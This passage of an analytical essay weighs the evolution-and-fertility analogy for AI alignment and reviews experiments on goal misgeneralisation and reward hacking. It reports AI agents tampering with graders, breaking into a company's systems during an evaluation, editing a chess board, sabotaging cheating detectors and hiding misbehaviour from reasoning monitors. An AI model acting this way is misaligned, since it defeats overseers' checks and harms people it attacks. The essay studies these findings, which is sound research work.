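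In the discussion under his post, Sotala accepted a weak version of the argument from evolution, that behaviour may drift by some unknown amount in new conditions. He rejected the strong version, that the human record shows an AI's behaviour will by default change catastrophically. A commenter replied that the weak version is enough for the argument. Some drives, such as curiosity or the fear of death, don't specify any particular action, so people work out new actions as their options change. For example, people eradicated smallpox once they became able to, without having acquired any new motive.

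Sotala answered that people in the distant past would have understood and cheered the eradication of smallpox, much as modern readers understand characters in Homer. He thinks people would generally still be happy with an AI whose behaviour changed only in that way. The two largely agree about what happened to humans but disagree about how much drift would be dangerous in an AI, and birth rates provide little evidence about that.

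### What genes cannot correct

Pope thinks the human case gives no evidence about AI. Genes change once a generation, while a brain learns continuously, making about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation by his conservative assumption of two a second. Selection can adjust the inborn rewards and the way the brain learns, but it can't correct a particular child who starts to value the wrong thing. To repeat the human case, developers would have to build a learner whose rewards are not based on human values, give it billions of times more computation than the process overseeing it, and leave it unsupervised.

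Pope compares people who draw lessons about AI from evolution to carmakers who study a company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other companies can avoid the problem by not using landmines. Zvi Mowshowitz replied that he would pay attention if the company also dominated the market and built the most functional cars in the world. One response to Mowshowitz is that the two situations have entirely different causes, so nothing can be learned from a superficial likeness. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* objects to Pope's account of history, in which only humans pass on what they learn. This objection matters more for how quickly an AI's abilities might grow than for whether its goals would shift.

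Pope had made a related point in 2022, in the comments on Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He argued that selection could not have made ancestral humans desire genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas an AI will presumably have some concept of human values while it is still in training. James Payor replied that gradient descent has no separate store of values to work on. It keeps whichever small changes improve the score, so it could leave a mess of partly useful tendencies, as selection did. Payor also thought that ancestral people had ideas close to fitness, such as the number of their descendants or the power of their family. Pope answered that the benefits of having more descendants come too late and too rarely for a brain to learn from them.

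Payor's second point is a good one, because people have presumably always known what grandchildren are, and a strong desire for as many as possible would have served fitness better in modern conditions than a desire for status. Samuelson and Swinkels's work on evolved tastes suggests that selection may have failed to produce this desire because it would have made little difference as long as sex reliably led to births.

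This reasoning may apply to AI even if Pope is right about everything else. If a system has no opportunity during training to deceive its overseers successfully, it will get the same score whether or not it is averse to deceiving them, so training will do little to make it averse. Developers can reduce the problem by including such opportunities in training, which natural selection could not do, but only if they think of them in advance.

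The LessWrong post on selective breeding takes a middle position. It argues that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection in the wild. A breeder can reject an animal because of its temperament, regardless of how many offspring it would have left. The comparison implies that developers have more control than the standard analogy suggests, but that they may still select for an outward sign of the quality they want rather than the quality itself.

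### Eight billion humans

Jacob Cannell draws the opposite lesson from human evolution. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he proposes judging selection by how many copies it produced of the genes that define a species. He gives a typical great ape species a score of 1 and humans a score of more than 10,000. He argues that if intelligence usually separated a species' motives from reproduction, we should expect to find the ruins of earlier species that became clever and then died out, but we don't.

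Critics in the comments objected that selection increases a gene's share of the population rather than its total number of copies. A commenter called TekhneMakre described a gene that helps its carriers relative to others while harming the whole species. Suppose carriers always have 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but everyone's reproduction falls by 30% once the gene is universal. Selection favours the gene at every step until everybody has it. A previously stable population then shrinks, because each member leaves an average of 0.77 offspring.

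Cannell replied that selection also acts on groups and whole species, and that humans are a success by any reasonable measure. He is right that low fertility hasn't made humans rare. But the population grew mostly because deaths fell before births did, which shows that people used technology to stay alive, not that they wanted descendants. This success may also be temporary, since world fertility is close to or already below replacement level.

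His choice of measure makes more sense for AI than for biology. Developers want good results overall, not for their system's goals to increase their share of anything, and might be satisfied with a system that produced those results while pursuing other goals. A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* similarly observes that genes copied themselves very successfully without making people want to copy genes. It is hard to know whether such a success will last when conditions change again.

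### People who want children

A simpler objection is that many people do want children, so selection must have partly worked. In response, Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their book, that people compete for promotions and places at famous universities far more than for chances to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with other molecular machinery, prevents every illness and leaves the child's personality unchanged. They expect many parents would be thrilled, because parents love their children and not their children's genes.

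They then apply this to AI, arguing that a system that cared about kindness only as people care about genetic fitness would eventually invent substitutes for kindness, much as people invented birth control, and would end up pursuing a "pointless shadow" of what anyone had hoped for. The DNA example is a guess, probably a good one, about how people would react to an imaginary treatment. It shows that parents' love doesn't depend on genes, but not whether an AI's version of kindness would be equally indifferent to what people value about kindness.

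Donating eggs or sperm is a better test than birth control, because a donor can have many biological children without paying to raise them. Dynomight mentions a Dutch man who may have about 1,000. In a comment on Soares's post, Ben Pace suggested that if people were maximising fitness, rich women would pay others to carry their embryos and some would have thousands of children. Shoshannah Tekofsky replied that a woman who tried it would face a severe backlash, and that her children might be shunned. These risks would deter even someone who wanted as many descendants as possible, but they can't easily explain why so few people seem to regret missing the opportunity.

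Tekofsky also said that she knew some people, currently a small minority, who based all their major decisions on the number and quality of their offspring. Another commenter, tailcalled, replied that most humans are therefore not maximising fitness. He added that modern children survive with little effort, so society invests much more in each child than fitness requires. The Swedish evidence supports his view, since descendants of small families did better at school than descendants of larger ones but did not have more children.

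Dynomight tries to measure how well selection did by splitting fitness into seven older goals and guessing how strongly modern people still pursue each one. Status gets 10 out of 10, avoiding hunger and cold 9.5, parenting 7 and friendship 6. The average across all seven is 8.2. The numbers are admittedly made up, but they illustrate that most old motives are still strong. Eli Tyre, in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, argues that the desire for status survived the move to technological civilisation especially well, which makes him less confident that selection failed.

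The survival of status-seeking is reassuring if developers can train directly for what they want, because it suggests that a trained system may keep pursuing that goal in new conditions. If they can train only for a stand-in, the same persistence is a problem. For example, on some accounts of the fertility decline, people have few children because they still want status so much.

### Whether continued selection would correct the error

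Tekofsky described the shortfall in births as a temporary lag. People who want children regardless of their sex drive will leave more descendants, so after enough generations that desire should be common. Genetic studies suggest that selection could raise fertility by around 0.2 children per generation. At that rate, making up the shortfall would take centuries, and conditions would have to stay fairly stable.

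Developers can retrain a model much faster than selection can change a species. But selection works on people automatically, since those with fewer children leave fewer copies of their genes, while an AI that pursues the wrong goal is selected against only if someone notices and stops using it. Thomas Kwa made a similar point to Tekofsky, that a very capable AI might face no further selection.

If selection does continue, its effect depends on what the environment rewards. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model a population of identical AI agents that must repeatedly choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In each generation the environment rewards only one of these, and it is the same one for every agent. Agents that made the other choice leave no copies. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations, and each successful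 agent leaves two copies. If a share *f* of the agents chooses the task, the population's long-run growth rate is

0.8 ln(2*f*) + 0.2 ln(2(1 − *f*)),

which is highest when *f* is 0.8. The population then grows by about 21% per generation. At 95% it grows by only 5%, and if every agent chooses the task, all of them disappear the first time the environment rewards conduct. Yet a single agent has the best chance of success if it always chooses the task, since it then succeeds 80% of the time. An agent that follows the 80–20 mixture succeeds only 68% of the time.

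Selection doesn't always favour what maximises an individual's expected success, even in the environment where it operates. This complicates the usual analogy, which assumes that proxies and target match until the environment changes. Tekofsky's expectation about humans is therefore a prediction about present conditions, not a general law that selection ends in minds that maximise fitness.

Brennan and colleagues also consider agents that learn from experience. An agent may learn to obey a rule where people reward obedience, and then move to a training environment that rewards only completed tasks. Suppose it chooses between obeying and breaking the rule in proportion to the past rewards for each, and has received 100 for obeying and none for breaking it. After 25 rewards for breaking the rule, it will break it a fifth of the time, and after 100, half the time. Further selection can therefore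 undo good behaviour as well as restore it. The outcome depends on what the next round of training rewards, just as in humans it depends on who is still having children.

### Evidence from AI systems themselves

The AI company Mechanize objects to any use of the analogy. Its essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* points out that millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations that never occurred in training, and rarely if ever catch them plotting to kill everyone. Mechanize complains that Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to set this direct evidence aside in favour of a theoretical link between evolution and gradient descent. The essay quotes the two arguing that current language models are "noisy sources of evidence" about their own motives.

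Mechanize is right that observations of AI systems should count for more than an analogy with humans, but those observations have become less reassuring. Brennan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents set up a shared message board and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded the agents, though it also found instances of refusal and restraint.

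The incident doesn't show that the evolutionary argument is correct, and Brennan and colleagues say it doesn't establish how the agents came to behave as they did. Agents that tamper with the grader to raise their score may be following their training objective too closely, whereas people who have two children are not maximizing their fitness. The analogy is more useful for suggesting what to look for than for choosing between explanations of an event like this.

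### Possible, usual or severe

People who cite low fertility as a warning may be claiming that a trained system's goals can diverge from what its training rewarded, that they usually will, or that the divergence will be severe. The evidence about births supports these three claims to very different degrees.

One good example is enough to show that selection can produce minds whose preferences depart from fitness, and the demographic transition is strong evidence that it can. Swedish and Finnish family records show that people with more children leave more descendants, and surveys show that most people want only about two children. Many people could therefore leave more descendants than they do and choose not to. This is weaker evidence that an unchanged evolved motive is responsible, since prices and copying explain much of the decline in births about as well. The case for such departures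 doesn't depend on births alone, however, because a taste for rich food that now makes people ill is a simpler example. Experiments with trained systems would have to test whether gradient descent can also produce them.

Births have fallen in almost every country, but these declines are not separate tests of the claim about frequency. People everywhere inherited much the same motives from common ancestors, and small families spread between countries through migration, news and television. The declines show that modern conditions reliably reduce births in one species, but not how often selection produces minds whose motives diverge from fitness. Measuring that would require many intelligent species that evolved separately and then changed their own environments.

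One species is weak evidence of how often divergence occurs. If we start by treating every possible frequency of divergence, from never to always, as equally likely, then after seeing one species diverge we should be 95% confident that the frequency lies between 16% and 99%. Even this calculation gives the case too much weight, because it assumes that humans are a random draw, when writers picked the human example because it shows divergence, and that selection and training are the same kind of process. Counting motives instead of species would provide more cases, but the result would depend on which motives were listed. Dynomight's seven goals mostly survived, while a list that began with the enjoyment of sugar and gambling might give the opposite impression.

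Even among humans, the gap between actual fertility and the level that would maximize fitness varies greatly. American fertility at the height of the baby boom was more than five times Taiwan's rate in 2025. Evolved motives can't differ that much between the two populations, so the size of the gap must depend heavily on people's surroundings. A forecast for AI would need to specify what options a system will have and what will constrain it, neither of which can be inferred from human birth rates.

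"Severe" also means different things in the two cases. A couple who stop at two children lose fitness, but that loss in itself harms nobody, and the couple may be happier for it. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that people will die. To get from lost fitness to deaths, they need further arguments that a system with the wrong goals would gain from harming people, could do so, and would act before its developers could correct it.

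## Experiments with artificial agents trained on proxy rewards

Researchers cannot rerun the demographic transition, and they have to estimate human fitness from counts of descendants. In experiments with artificial agents, they can define success, change the environment and repeat the run hundreds of times. This lets them test directly whether a process that selects for one thing produces a learner that pursues another, and what that learner does in new conditions.

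### Searching for the best reward

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether agents could learn if natural selection were their only feedback. Their simulated agents inherited a way of evaluating their situation, which guided what they learned during their lives. Populations that both evolved and learned were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than those that did only one.

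Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto later made it possible to compare an inherited reward with the target of selection. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. The agent never sees its fitness, only a reward *r*. The researchers run whole lifetimes with many different rewards and keep the one with the highest average fitness:

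*r*\* = the reward *r* that maximises E[*F*(*h*)],

where *h* is everything that happens in the life of an agent learning from *r*, and *F* is the fitness of that life. One of the candidates rewards the agent for fitness and nothing else, so the best reward can't do worse than that one. The experiments tested whether it could do better.

In Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, the clearest case is a small foraging world with three dead-end corridors:

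1. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the agent can see it only when standing on the same square.
2. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors.
3. The agent's fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.
4. The agent plans using what it has learned about the world, but it can't take into account where it has just eaten. It therefore expects food in places where it found food before.

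The researchers considered rewards with two parts, one for eating and one for novelty. The novelty reward for an action is 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in the same situation.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
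| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Agents rewarded only for eating usually got stuck after about one worm. The best reward put almost seven times as much weight on novelty as on food, which kept the agent moving from corridor to corridor. The novelty reward made up for the agent's poor memory, much as a taste for food makes up for a person's ignorance of nutrition in Samuelson and Swinkels's model. An agent that could remember where it had eaten would need this reward less.

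Singh and colleagues didn't test this reward in a different kind of world, but judging from their numbers, an agent with it would keep walking away from unlimited food if every new worm appeared exactly where the last one had been. By staying in one place, the agent could eat at nearly every step, but it would get a reward of only 0.147 each time and almost nothing for novelty. An action it had not taken for ten steps would give it a reward of 0.989 × 0.9, or about 0.89. The agent rewarded only for eating would do far better, because its belief that food stays in one place, mistaken in the original world, would be true here.

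In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) put food in one corner of a grid and water in another. Only eating added to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. The ideal penalty for being thirsty while hungry was 0.04. Agents that valued water too highly spent so much time drinking that they ate less.

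If the environment changed so that thirsty agents could eat, an agent that was still learning should soon stop fetching water and stay by the food, because the best reward gave 1.0 for a meal eaten while thirsty and only 0.5 for one eaten just after drinking. The old dislike of thirst would remain but would be too weak to matter. An outdated reward can therefore be disastrous or almost harmless, depending on how strong it is and what has changed.

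In a third experiment, an observer could easily mistake useful behaviour for mismatch. Agents had to open boxes to get food, and in one condition the boxes stayed empty for the first half of each agent's life. The best reward still encouraged the agents to open them, which added nothing to fitness for 10,000 steps but meant the agents were ready when food appeared. The best reward also depended on the environment. Opening a box while the other was closed improved a hungry agent's reward by 0.12 when there was always food and by 0.04 when food came late. Singh and colleagues don't report how well either reward worked in the other condition, so the difference doesn't show how much fitness agents would lose with the wrong reward.

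### Running past the coin

In those experiments the reward itself was a proxy, but an agent can also learn to pursue a proxy when its reward is exactly what the designer wants. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this, using a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives it its only reward, 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

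The agent could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies. Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from failures in which the agent gets stuck or dies. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training, and was apparently easier to learn.

An agent can collect many coins without having learned to aim for them. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that was trained on 100,000 levels and still got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the coin was moved. But a baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent would pick up the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The small difference could have come from avoiding monsters and lava. Counts of children are similarly weak evidence of motives, because people can have children without aiming to.

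More varied training greatly reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it in the test. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level learned to find coins anywhere. But in a maze game where agents had to find a piece of cheese, they kept heading for the top right corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area during training.

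Another game resembles Kaplan's account of wealth. Agents collected keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, half the keys were useless, but agents went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chests. Parents in Kaplan's theory likewise keep accumulating resources after more resources no longer lead to more descendants. The game shows that a learner can behave this way, but it doesn't establish that parents do so for the same reason.

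Experimenters can also test competing explanations of what an agent is pursuing. The CoinRun agent might have been trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the system that predicts future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. That part had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions, so even an accurate reading of the predicted rewards would not have shown where the agent would go.

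### Tests on language models

Language models can behave in many more ways than game agents, and what they learn from one task can affect their behaviour in others. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model did not. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

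Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models trained to exploit coding tests later behaved badly in other safety tests. In 12% of trials, one model tried to sabotage code for detecting such cheating. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable largely prevented the wider bad behaviour, although the model still exploited the tests.

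These experiments support the general worry that training can have effects outside the training task that the training score doesn't reveal. They are weaker evidence for the specific pattern in CoinRun, where the reward was correct, because these models were learning from bad examples or flawed tests. The comparison conditions are perhaps the most informative, since similar code or cheating had different effects depending on the context in which the model learned it.

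Brennan and colleagues show how higher stakes alone can change an agent's behaviour. They model an agent that gives fixed weights to completing its task and obeying a rule. Suppose the probability that it breaks the rule is

1/(1 + e^(5 − *s*)),

where *s* is the value of the task. The agent breaks the rule about 2% of the time when *s* is 1, half the time when *s* is 5 and more than 99% of the time when *s* is 10. Tests with unimportant tasks would make it look safe, although its weights never change.

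An agent that learns the balance from experience can avoid this, but it may forget. In the earlier example, 25 rewards for breaking a rule led an obedient agent to break it a fifth of the time. If that agent remembered only its last 50 rewards, it would break the rule half the time. Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks and found that both the training target and the amount of experience the network kept affected what it learned. They don't claim that the same mechanisms govern deployed language models.

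### Reward hacking without a new environment

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in a way that defeats its purpose. It can happen in the training environment, whereas goal misgeneralisation appears when conditions change. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent whose goal has misgeneralised does badly on its original reward, while an agent exploiting a badly specified reward does well on it. For example, an agent that runs past the coin gets no reward, but one that found a bug that added coins to its total would get a high score.

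In one experiment that Brennan and colleagues cite, language models that couldn't beat a chess engine by normal play sometimes edited the board. In another, researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under enough pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. The penalty had become another proxy that a model could satisfy without doing what the researchers wanted.

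Cheating can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how it scored cheating. In a hypothetical case, a model passes 60 of 100 tasks of the same length, 15 of them by cheating. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 45% if it counts as failure and 53% if the evaluators drop those 15 tasks. Tasks of this length would fall within the model's time horizon under the first and third rules but not the second.

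If the reward is sexual pleasure, contraception looks more like reward hacking than like the goal misgeneralisation of an agent that runs past the coin, because couples get the reward without the pregnancy that used to follow. But this comparison leaves out couples who relied on withdrawal or abstinence. The desire for a few well-provided children, which now leads people to have fewer descendants than they could, is closer to goal misgeneralisation.

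### What one proof says about fixed proxies

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a very capable agent that pursues a fixed proxy for what its designer wants. The proxy is "consequentialist", meaning it scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. The designer has to specify it before the agent learns which outcomes are possible. The agent then learns about its environment and chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy reward.

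They compare two kinds of ignorance. An untrained robot that acts without knowing anything will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world to achieve it. A catastrophe, in their definition, is a result below a threshold *V* that lies between these two levels. Their first theorem says that to stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

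*D*/*p*

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here *p* is the largest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. *D* measures how far the threshold is above the results of maximising an arbitrary goal:

*D* = *V* log₂(*V*/*q*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *q*)),

where *q* is the average result of maximising the best such arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation. The division by *p* reflects the designer's ignorance of what will be possible. Describing one good outcome isn't enough if the agent can't reach it, so the designer has to provide many alternatives.

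If *V* is 0.5, *q* is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits, which is only about 300 kilobytes, or roughly the text of a short novel. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive amounts by supposing that a single outcome could take terabytes to specify and that the designer might need millions or billions of them. The theorem proves that a safe proxy needs a minimum amount of information, but the claim that nobody could supply it depends on how rare good outcomes are and how hard any one of them is to reach.

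The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the others, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about similar ones. This is unrealistic, since people who dislike one blackout will dislike most blackouts. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters with the same value, but it still treats the clusters as independent. Another assumption is that the designer's values are unrelated to what the environment makes possible.

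A third, more encouraging theorem shows that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the harmless baseline if the agent pursues it only weakly and stays close to its starting behaviour. Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the objective as the designer sees what the agent does. They claim in their summary that the results apply to any objective from modern industrial AI development. But they acknowledge that many deployed systems have stopped learning and aren't explicitly maximising an objective, and they leave the safety of such systems to future work.

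Evolved motives partly resemble the fixed proxy in this model, because selection shaped them before modern options existed. But people have several motives that limit one another, and they don't maximise any of them with full knowledge. The theorem is about agents that pursue one objective with extreme competence, so low fertility is neither an example of it nor evidence against it.

### How closely the experiments resemble the fertility case

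| Feature of the fertility case | Searches for the best reward | CoinRun and similar games |
|---|---|---|
| One process shapes the motives and another learns from them | Yes | No, one training process does both |
| The proxy served the target in the old conditions | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions then changed | Not tested outside the worlds searched | Yes |
| Individuals learned from one another | No | No |
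| Individuals changed their own environment | No | No |

The search for a good reward fits Pope's analogy between evolution and AI training, while CoinRun fits the analogy made by Hubinger and colleagues. Only CoinRun directly tests how agents behave after conditions change.

The CoinRun tests also show what happens when a proxy and its target diverge, but they don't measure how often this happens. The researchers chose to move the coin away from the end of the level. If they had changed the background colour instead, "go right" might have worked just as well as before. The fertility case has a similar bias.

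People also understand what evolution selected for, whereas the CoinRun agent may never have learned that the coin mattered apart from its position. Language models are more like people in this respect, since they can often describe what their developers want while doing something else.

A test closer to the demographic transition would search for reward functions in one environment, then keep them fixed while new agents grew up in another, where effort spent on each offspring no longer increased the number of descendants. Some agents would learn alone and others would copy successful neighbours. If both groups had too few offspring, the old reward function would be enough to explain the shortfall. If only the copying group did, copying would matter more.
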